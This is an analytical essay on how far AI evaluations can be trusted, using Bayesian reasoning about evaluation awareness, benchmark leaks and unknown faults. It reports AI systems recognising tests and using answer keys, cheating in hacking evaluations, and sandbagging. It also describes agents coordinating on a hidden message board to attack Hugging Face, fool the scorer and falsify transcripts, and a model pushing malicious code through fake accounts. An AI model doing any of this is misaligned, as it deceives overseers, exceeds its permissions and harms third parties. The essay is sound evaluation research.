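Leaked answers and broken tests exist before any model takes the test, so an evaluator can often treat them as equally likely whether the model is good or bad. Other faults come from the model. A model may recognise that it is taking a safety test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well only for that reason, producing a false pass. A safe model would have behaved well anyway, so the chance of a false pass depends on the model's safety, which the test should measure.

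### How recognition weakens a good result

Suppose a safe model behaves well in a test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Good behaviour then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 (0.95 / 0.3), which takes an evaluator from even odds to a probability of 0.76 that the model is safe. Now suppose that unsafe models recognise the test 80% of the time, and that when they do, they behave well with probability 0.95:

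P(good behaviour given unsafe) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82

The ratio falls to about 1.2 (0.95 / 0.82), and the probability of "safe" rises only from 0.5 to 0.54.

Safe models behave well with probability 0.95 whether or not they recognise the test, so how often they recognise it makes no difference here. How strongly a good result indicates safety depends on how much recognising the test changes the behaviour of unsafe models. A survey of how often models in general recognise tests doesn't measure that, and the evaluator doesn't know which models are unsafe.

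Adding more items of the same kind doesn't help much. If an unsafe model recognises either the whole test or none of it, the same ceiling applies as for any shared fault. With an 80% chance of recognition, that ceiling is 1.25 (1 / 0.8).

| How often unsafe models recognise the test | Ratio after one good result | Highest ratio from any number of items | Highest probability of "safe", from even odds |
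|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.2 | No limit | Close to 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.51 |

A model that recognises one test item will probably also recognise others that share its format and source, so adding more of the same items may not make up for recognition. If models recognised each item independently, an evaluator could make up for 80% recognition by using about eight times as many items.

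Bad behaviour keeps more of its value as evidence than good behaviour does. When models don't recognise the test, an unsafe model is 14 times as likely to misbehave as a safe one (0.7 / 0.05). If the unsafe model has an 80% chance of recognising the test, it is still 3.6 times as likely to misbehave (0.18 / 0.05). An evaluator who starts at even odds and then sees bad behaviour would put the probability that the model is unsafe at 0.78.

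A spotless record can also be evidence that a model is unsafe. Suppose an unsafe model recognises the test and never misbehaves on it, while a safe model misbehaves by accident on 5% of items. A safe model then has only a 36% chance of completing 20 items without misbehaving, and a model that does so has only a 0.31 probability of being safe. METR (2026) raised a similar worry after evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found the openness reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to escape detection. METR added that no ordinary test before release could settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

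### Two runs that identified the benchmark

BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on its 1,266 problems, with several agents working together. In 11 cases the answer came from benchmark material rather than research, according to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's investigation. Most of these were ordinary leaks through papers and blog posts. In two runs, however, the model inferred that it might be in an evaluation, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model ruled out another benchmark along the way by checking 122 of that benchmark's questions.

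When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 flagged problems, Opus 4.6 still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged problems, of which it still solved five, and Anthropic lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%. Anyone choosing between models can ignore differences this small. The two runs matter more for what they imply about other tests, because the model identified the benchmark from the problem itself. The count also leaves out any run in which a model recognised the test but did the research anyway.

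Recognising a test helps a model game it only if the model also correctly guesses what the test measures. The news site Forkast describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game the test, it was completely wrong about which behaviour Apollo was measuring. If unsafe models in the earlier example misread the test that often and otherwise behaved as usual, only 24% of them would behave well because of the test. The ratio for a good result would recover from 1.2 to 2.1. But the 70% comes from one test of one model, and a model that guessed better would bring the ratio back down.

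### Cheating on tests of ability

In a test of ability, the more common problem is cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for it in hacking tests where a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. A language model read the full record of each run and flagged such shortcuts. All five models tested tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

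These figures count attempts, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand so that successful cheating doesn't inflate its published results. The figures are minimums because the monitor misses some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal. Questioning the models could not replace monitoring them, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning.

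When a model cheats often, the evaluator's scoring policy can determine the result. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, and the same data gave three very different answers:

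| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure treats it as proof that the model couldn't do the task. That can be badly wrong, since Jain found that Opus 4.8 still solved most SWE-Bench Pro tasks after losing access to the answers. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative, so that choice isn't neutral either. METR endorsed none of the three numbers. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

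Cheating undercuts the evidence that the model can do long tasks, because it could also explain a high score. It also rebuts the claim that the model reliably does what its developers intend, because each attempt to cheat is a case in which it didn't.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent received a program with a known vulnerability and had to exploit it to obtain hidden data, called a flag. Hundreds of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents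 had sent one another.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, they had a method for producing the flag for any task, and METR believes OpenAI's scorer would have accepted flags produced this way. The agents had read the benchmark's paper, though, and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they put most of their effort into learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly for this purpose, and less to steal answers.

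OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). The incident is therefore strong evidence that such behaviour is possible, but it provides little evidence about how often released models behave this way.

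The failure also broke two assumptions that evaluators rarely list. The first is that 1,200 agents will produce 1,200 independent results. If the agents share a method, their combined results could provide little more evidence than a single result. The second is that a transcript is a true record of what an agent did. Jain relied on transcripts to find copying in SWE-Bench Pro, and AISI relies on them to find cheating, but agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. METR saw only small, obvious trials of the technique, and the agents reasoned about tricking the scorer, not people. However, METR could not rule out better falsifications that it had missed.

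Broken tasks, a familiar fault, helped cause these new ones. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible to complete as intended. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* cites METR's estimate that this was true of 30% to 40% of the target programs, and argues that people should stop using the benchmark. Broken tasks mostly made scores too low in the coding benchmarks, but in ExploitGym they left agents with no legitimate way to score.

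OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and chose the dates it covered, which excluded earlier incidents in training and later ones on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR states that no redaction mattered to its conclusions except where noted. The investigators had no access to the main model, and they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case an AI reader failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was deceptive. These problems cast more doubt on whether the account is complete than on its main findings, because the investigators had the agents' own messages.

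### Changing what a model believes

A model that writes "this is a test" might have behaved the same way without that thought. To find out whether a belief affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change the belief. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* with beliefs about graders, the automatic processes that score a model's output. If a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves like one that tries to do what the developers intend, so good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 between these two motives.

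Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

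| Snapshot | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The last column corresponds to an honesty test in which the model expects a reward for honesty. The late snapshot would score higher on this test, since it keeps its promise 91% of the time, against 76% for the earlier one. But its honesty depends far more on what it expects the grader to reward, so an evaluator who used the test to find the model that would stay honest without such a reward would pick the wrong one.

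The exact percentages deserve some caution because both sets of documents made the earlier snapshot break fewer promises than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general. The gap between the columns is therefore more informative than either column alone. It grew from 16 to 78 points, and the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, though not equally in each. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce grader-seeking, but not how much remains in a released model, because the snapshots had no safety training.

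Someone reading only the model's reasoning would have missed some of this. In tests for grader-seeking, two of the snapshots wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%.

### The AISI replay

AISI's own hacking tests produced a contrary example. Its incident report, quoted in Willison (2026), lists 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges in late July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

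Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. If that belief caused the attacks, the model might not attack people it knew were real, so the evaluator should give the attacks less weight as evidence that it is unsafe, perhaps much less. In the earlier example, bad behaviour was 14 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. If half of all safe models believed the targets were simulated, and those models attacked 40% of the time, that ratio would fall to about 3.

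AISI checked by replaying the incident in a simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They considered the model's reasons for thinking the targets were simulated to be invalid, and they saw similar results in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On this evidence, the discount from 14 to 3 would be a mistake for Mythos 5.

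However, the model may not have believed what AISI told it. A capable model can take a statement in its instructions as part of a test, which is partly why Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs through training. The model's direct answers about harming real people make disbelief less likely but don't rule it out, because a model's answer to a separate question may not reflect what guided its actions.

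Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, and they more often said that they were being tested. Either better training or better recognition of tests would explain the improvement. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which it was. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the replay, so repeating it won't show which is right, but an experiment that changed the newer models' beliefs through training might.

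### Unconsidered or underweighted

People had predicted much of this. *EvalSafetyGap* traces the general problem to Goodhart's law, an idea from economic policy that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves perfectly during evaluation and very differently in use. METR had already found, in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), that models knew their cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway.

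Some warnings were much more specific. An OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board during training in May 2026, seven weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. AISI had not told its models to avoid manipulating people. Cyber Daily quotes its explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. The people concerned could see these possibilities but gave them too little weight.

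Other parts of the Hugging Face incident surprised even specialists. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes five mistaken expectations that Cotra, one of the METR investigators, held at the start. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and wanted the answer keys, and had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the others. Cotra had seen reports that agents were leaving one another notes, but gave these too little weight, thinking they might be a garbled account of something ordinary. The sacrifices for the group, however, seem to have been new.

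Whether a fault counts as unconsidered depends on how specifically we describe it. Most lists of possible faults had included "models may game tests" for years, but probably few included "agents in separate runs may pool their results". An evaluator would know to check that runs are independent only from the second description.

Ordinary conditionalization is enough for an underweighted fault. Suppose an evaluator had assigned a 5% probability to unsafe models recognising a test 80% of the time, and 95% to their never recognising it. A good result would have had a likelihood ratio of 2.9. If new evidence raises the 5% to 90%, the ratio falls to 1.2. The evaluator has to revise the probability and act on it, but doesn't need a new hypothesis. Longer lists of possible faults would not have helped OpenAI in May, because a warning had already arrived. In such cases, the remedy is to make sure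 the warning reaches the people who run the tests.

An evaluator who never considered a fault has no earlier estimate of it to revise. Discovering such a fault also gives the evaluator more reason to expect further surprises than discovering that the estimate for a listed fault was wrong.

A developer has an incentive to call a fault unforeseeable, because that excuses having ignored a warning. Critics with hindsight can err the other way by reading a general warning as a specific prediction, which makes the old list look more complete than it was. A written record from before the event helps settle whether the fault was foreseeable, if it is specific enough to have changed the design of the test. The May observation at OpenAI meets that standard. The 2019 paper gave evaluators a reason to distrust good behaviour in a safety test, but no reason to check whether 1,200 agents could talk to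 one another.

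## How much doubt to carry over to other tests and to faults not yet found

Anyone who hears that agents shared a message board during ExploitGym has to reconsider other tests that ran many agents on similar software, and has reason to expect faults that nobody has described yet. How much to doubt another test depends on what it has in common with ExploitGym, and how much to allow for undescribed faults depends mainly on how often testers have been surprised before.

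### From one leaked benchmark to another

Suppose a company relies on two coding benchmarks, A and B, whose tasks come from the same public websites. The developer of the company's model tries to filter those websites out of the training data. The company thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the filter failed, in which case each benchmark leaked with probability 0.8. If the filter worked, each could still have leaked some other way, such as through a blog post, with probability 0.05. Then:

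P(B leaked) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

An audit now finds that A leaked. This raises the probability that the filter failed from 0.2 to 0.8 (0.16 / 0.20), which changes the estimate for B:

P(B leaked given A leaked) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65

The audit of A makes a pass on B much weaker evidence that a model is capable, even though nobody has checked B. The pass rates are still 0.9 for a capable model or any model that has seen the answers, and 0.1 for an incapable model that hasn't. Before the audit, a pass on B would have raised the probability that the model is capable from 0.5 to 0.78. After the audit, a pass raises that probability only to 0.59.

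The extra doubt about B comes entirely from the filter. If the auditor establishes that the filter worked and that A leaked through a blog post, the company should lower its doubt about B to 0.05, which is less than before the audit. Doubt about a third benchmark with private tasks would stay the same either way. An evaluator therefore needs to know what caused a fault, such as how the answers leaked, to decide how much to doubt other benchmarks.

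Doubt about one model's score can also extend to other models' scores, because developers train on much of the same web data. OpenAI tested models from three developers and found that models from all three had memorised some of SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that agree because they share a method

When other tests rank the models in the same order as a faulty test, their agreement supports that ranking only if they don't share the faulty assumption. If two tests use the same language model as a judge, and the judge scores long answers higher, both will favour wordy models whether or not those models are better. A third test with the same judge adds little evidence, for the same reason that extra items add little to a test that may have leaked as a whole.

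*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* looks for this effect in benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, some of which use multiple-choice questions and some a language-model judge. Benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if they shared a scoring format or were meant to measure the same concept, but format was about twice as strong a predictor (a coefficient of 0.275, against 0.138 for concept). With format reduced to whether a benchmark used a language-model judge, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and that for concept was close to zero.

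One multiple-choice test of refusal, for example, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests scored by a judge. The study found a similar pattern in tests of social bias, where a benchmark's results for gender resembled its own results for race more than they resembled another benchmark's results for gender.

The study doesn't show that the judges are wrong, because they mark free-form answers and some models may be better at writing those. The researchers also had to use existing benchmarks, which weren't designed to differ only in format. But anyone who cites five judged benchmarks as five confirmations of a model's quality should first find out how often the judge errs.

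Companies releasing a model often report only one bias benchmark, so there is no second test to compare it with. That benchmark is the accuracy score on BBQ, which asks about ambiguous social situations. The study found that this score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. If it mostly measures reasoning, its agreement with reasoning tests is no evidence that a model is unbiased.

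### How common the shared causes are

Bean and colleagues provide the best available figures on how benchmarks get their tasks and scores. They began with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445, and answered a set of questions about each.

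| Possible shared cause | Benchmarks affected |
|---|---|
| Tasks from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Tasks from human exams and other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Tasks written by language models | 31.2% |
| A language-model judge for at least some scoring | 17.1% |

The categories overlap, and 7.7% of the benchmarks took all their tasks from one other benchmark. (Elsewhere the paper gives 38.2% as the share that reuse either benchmarks or exams, which can't be right if 42.6% reuse benchmarks alone.)

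The review also found that nearly every article had a weakness in validity in at least one area. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. Only 16.0% of all the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena.

These figures are an imperfect guide to how often benchmarks fail. An article that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a sound test. Two experts reading the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. But because reuse is so common, the review does justify checking where a benchmark's tasks came from before treating it as independent of another.

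### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Checking for shared causes can spread doubt to other tests only about faults that somebody has already found. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that a history of missed possibilities is a reason to expect more of them. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, but this reasoning fails if they never considered the true theory. Stanford uses historical cases to argue that scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported equally well and that later scientists adopted.

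Charles Darwin, for instance, proposed that parts of the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, it did not occur to Darwin that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both develop from the same line of inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives to their own fundamental theories.

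Past scientific failures may somewhat exaggerate the present danger in benchmarking, because there are now far more scientists, with better methods. An auditor can read a test's code and the records of a model's attempts, whereas Darwin could not examine the material of heredity in this way. But models keep changing, while heredity worked the same way before and after Darwin. The agents that set up a message board did not exist when researchers designed the first coding benchmarks.

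Stanford's argument supports reserving some probability for unknown faults, but it doesn't say how much.

### Counting what has turned up once

Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, discusses a simpler problem that does have numerical answers. A traveller in unfamiliar country expects to see crows but sees a giant panda. The traveller had not assigned a probability to seeing a panda, but can still use the variety of species seen so far to judge how likely the next animal is to be a new species.

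A formula for this comes from Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, who gives much of the credit to the mathematician Alan Turing. If there are N cases, and n₁ kinds have appeared exactly once, then:

P(next case is a new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

In a hypothetical set of 20 audits of different benchmarks, five found nothing wrong, five found over-strict tests, five found leaked answers, and each of the other five found a fault that no other audit found. The estimated chance that the next audit finds a new kind of fault is 5/20, or 25%. If that figure is right, the chance that at least one of the next four audits finds one is 68% (1 − 0.75⁴).

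The formula works because if you set aside one of the 20 audits at random, there is a 5 in 20 chance that its finding appears in none of the other 19. That finding would have been new to someone who had seen only those 19.

De Morgan's rule gives only 1 in 21, or about 5%, for the same audits. Zabell describes the rule as an urn with a single black ball, which stands for something new, and one more coloured ball after every draw. The chance of drawing the black ball depends only on the number of draws, so it would be about 5% even if all 20 audits had found the same thing. The rule therefore leaves out what the audits found, which is the most important evidence here.

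The two-parameter formula that Schipper uses depends on the number of kinds found. With α at 0.5, θ at 1 and the eight kinds of result the audits have produced, it gives 5 in 21, or 24%. But the auditor has to choose α and θ, while Good's formula uses only the counts.

The 0.25 is still a rough estimate. Good notes that the method is more reliable when n₁ is large. With only 20 audits, chance could easily move the count of five up or down by two, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35. The estimate also depends on how the auditor sorts the faults. If two of the unique faults are really the same kind, it falls to 0.15. If the five cases of over-strict tests had five different causes and the auditor lists them separately, it rises to 0.5.

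The formula also predicts only the faults that auditors will find. If a model recognises tests and leaves no trace of doing so, every audit will miss the fault and the count will omit it. An evaluator worried about such faults needs a larger reserve than one based on audits alone.

### Whether audits resemble a random sample

Good assumes a random sample from a fixed population, so, as with De Morgan's rule, the order of the audits should make no difference. Auditors can check this against their records. Suppose all five unique faults turned up in the last ten audits. If order made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1.6%. Good's formula would still give 0.25, but half of the recent audits found something new, so 0.5 would be a better guess at the chance that the next one will too.

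New kinds of fault may well cluster like this, because new abilities in models make new faults possible. A model that can't run commands can't read the fix in a project's history. Once models can run commands, older audits are little help in estimating how often they read the fix.

Auditors also choose where to look. OpenAI's 2024 screeners answered two set questions about each task, so they were likely to miss a fault that neither question covered. If most auditors work from a checklist, unusual faults will be undercounted and the estimate will be too low. But an auditor who finds a new kind of fault is more likely to publish than one who finds nothing wrong, which would make the estimate too high.

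These biases don't cancel in any predictable way. In the example, an evaluator could defend a reserve of 10% to 50% for a new kind of fault, but not one below 1%.

### Planning for one's own surprise

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can rationally expect their awareness to grow without knowing what they will become aware of. They can learn from experience that some situations, especially new or complicated ones, tend to produce surprises. They can represent the expected surprise with a "subjective catch-all", which covers only what they suspect they are missing, not everything they have actually missed.

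Steele and Stefánsson then propose a rule called Awareness Reflection. If you expect only to become more aware, and no less rational or informed, your present probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities you might later have, weighted by how likely you think each one is. The rule extends an older principle about expecting new evidence. An audit would normally bring evidence as well as awareness.

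Suppose a model passes a test and an evaluator puts the probability that it is capable at 0.9. The evaluator thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the next audit of the test will find a new fault that brings this probability back to 0.5, and otherwise expects it to stay at 0.9. The average is 0.80 (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9), so the evaluator should use 0.80 now, before the audit.

The evaluator's probability can still change under this rule, and after the audit it will be either 0.5 or 0.9. The rule applies only to people who can say what probabilities they might end up with, which is difficult if the next discovery could change what "capable" means.

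A sceptic could object that such a vague doubt can't guide action, because it seems to apply to every test, no experiment can remove it, and anyone can use it to dismiss a result they dislike.

Steele and Stefánsson reply that people already act on loosely described possibilities. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may take account of "some unusual road incident" without listing specific ones, such as collisions or swooping magpies. A more serious example is a policymaker deciding whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The policymaker might favour going ahead under every outcome they can name, but still refuse because unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often been bad.

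This reply is convincing when we know from experience whether unforeseen faults tend to raise or lower scores. Many faults in coding benchmarks made correct work fail, and a fault of that kind doesn't weaken a pass. If half of the new faults didn't weaken the pass, the evaluator's 0.80 would become 0.85. The doubt also matters less to a company choosing between two models that took the same test than to a company deciding whether to release a model.

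The worry about misuse is harder to dismiss, but an evaluator can reduce it by using past audits to set the reserve before seeing the result, then applying it equally to welcome and unwelcome results.

### Doubts in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as aviation often justify trust in a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. They call a possible reason to doubt the argument a defeater, as philosophers do. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small drone. The claim is that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated."

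Gohar and colleagues sorted published defeaters into seven categories, including faulty logic, changed operating conditions and poor evidence. Leaked benchmark answers would fall under poor evidence. The categories help reviewers search for defeaters more systematically, but the researchers found only six usable safety arguments, in ten papers. They warn that relying on published cases may reinforce known patterns and overlook new risks.

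In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to an argument that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through hacking. Part of that argument is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, which may include attacks nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outside challengers to look for flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

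Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of the argument. For a fragment with seven parts, all necessary and independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With a hundred parts, each would need about 99.95%. They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, particularly when it depends on judgements about the future.

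The calculation covers only the defeaters of the seven listed parts. If the developer also reserves 5% for a defeater that nobody has raised, confidence in the fragment falls from 95% to about 90%. Even if the developer were certain about all seven parts, confidence in the fragment would then be only 95%.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing have a 1% chance of both failing. But if there is a 5% chance of a fault that defeats both, such as a broken script that scores both sets of tests, the chance that both fail is at least 5%.

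In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that safety cases written with AI can look coherent even when nobody involved understands them. They propose requiring the people who approve a system to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument, and to record what they don't understand and whether it matters. Those people can also treat unease as a prompt to look for defeaters.

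A record like this would help investigators judge later whether a fault was unforeseen. People can use it to note that something seems wrong before they can say what, though they can't list a possibility that hasn't occurred to anyone. The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on a published argument that advanced AI would cause human extinction. They have not yet used their tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

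### A risk target with an honest reserve

Suppose a regulator requires the probability of serious harm from an AI system to be no more than 1 in 10,000. The developer's tests show exactly that figure, provided they have no unknown fault. The developer gives a probability of 0.05 to such a fault, and thinks the probability of harm would then be 1 in 100. The total risk is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

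This is six times the limit, and most of it comes from the reserve. More tests that might share the same fault could at best remove the first term, leaving a risk of 5 in 10,000. Even with no risk from known causes, the developer could meet the target only by justifying a reserve of 1% or less.

Audits are unlikely to establish that the chance of finding a new kind of fault is below 1% per audit. A developer would need about 300 comparable audits in a row without such a finding to be reasonably sure of that. Even if the chance were 1% per audit, there would still be about a 5% chance that 300 in a row would find nothing new. Models and tests would change many times before anyone completed that many audits.

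The developer could instead reduce the harm an unknown fault would do, for example by having people check the system's work or limiting what it can access. If that lowered the probability of harm, given a fault, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the reserve would use only half of the permitted risk. The tests would then have to show that the risk from everything else is at most about 1 in 19,000. The safeguards could have unknown faults too, so this works only if they don't rely on the same assumptions as the tests.

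The original risk of 6 in 10,000 would be well within a looser limit of 1 in 100. But for a catastrophe, a regulator might want a limit of one in a million. With the safeguards in place, the developer would then need a reserve of no more than 0.1%, and no realistic number of audits could justify one that small. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper leaves open whether any practical method can provide enough confidence for the most serious harms.

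## Deciding whether to repair, re-score or retire a benchmark

An evaluator who finds a fault in a benchmark also has to decide what to do with the scores already published. They can drop or fix the bad items and re-score the models, keep only the ranking, adjust the scores for an estimated bias, or stop using the test. The choice depends on which conclusions the old results can still support.

| Response | When it is reasonable |
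|---|---|
| Drop or correct bad items and re-score | The evaluator can identify the bad items and has every model's answers to them, and the remaining items still represent the construct |
| Keep only the ranking | The fault affects all the models about equally, or the gaps between them are larger than the fault could produce |
| Correct for an estimated bias | The evaluator has measured the test's error rates for each model |
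| Stop using the test | Nobody can tell which items or models the fault affected, or the sound items no longer separate the models |

Correcting FrontierMath's answer key reportedly left its ranking of models intact. But a few bad questions can decide the order when most models get nearly everything right, as they do on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Although only about 5% of its questions were invalid, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that revising the test moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest.

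Correcting scores for a bias takes separate error rates for each model, because the bias can affect some models more than others. Suppose a coding test rejects 20% of correct patches and accepts 5% of bad ones. By the same correction as for a language-model grader, a model that passes 64% of the tasks has solved about 79% of them. But if another model is good at guessing hidden requirements, the test might reject only 10% of its correct patches. For that model, a 64% pass rate would mean it had solved about 69% of the tasks.

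Dropping items can change what a test measures, especially if the bad ones are mostly of one type. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) found that the top models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could rank almost last when asked to complete passages on the subject.

### Why total scores are not enough

Suppose models A and B take a test of 500 multiple-choice questions, and A scores 420 and B scores 400. An auditor then finds that the answer key is wrong for 60 questions. A company that has only the totals can work out that A got between 360 and 420 of the 440 sound questions right and B got between 340 and 400, so either model could be ahead.

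The company can decide by checking A's and B's answers to individual questions. If A matched the wrong key on 30 of the 60 faulty questions and B on 6, A has 390 marks on the sound questions and B has 394. With 30 such matches, A may have memorised the key, which would make its other 390 marks unreliable too. In that case, the company could re-score B but would need a different test for A.

Some faults lie in the set of questions as a whole. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyses 1,000 deduction puzzles about which animals fear which others. The puzzles fell into groups according to the animal in the answer, so a model's results depended partly on which animals it tended to name. Each puzzle's answer key may be correct, and dropping a few puzzles would not fix the test.

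The paper also describes an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models and replies to two objections to publishing such data. The first is that publication would leak the questions, but developers could limit leaks by keeping some items private or delaying release. The second is that it would take extra work, but developers already have the responses and mostly need to convert and check them.

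### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Truong and colleagues use such data to decide which questions experts should check. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that score contains everything the test can tell us about a model's ability, the results must follow the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

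The Rasch model implies that a more able AI model is more likely to answer any given question correctly, so results on each question should correlate positively with total scores. If good models fail a question that weak models pass, something may be wrong with the question. Suppose five models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a test, and the answer key marks only the last two right on one question. The correlation between that question and the total score is −0.87.

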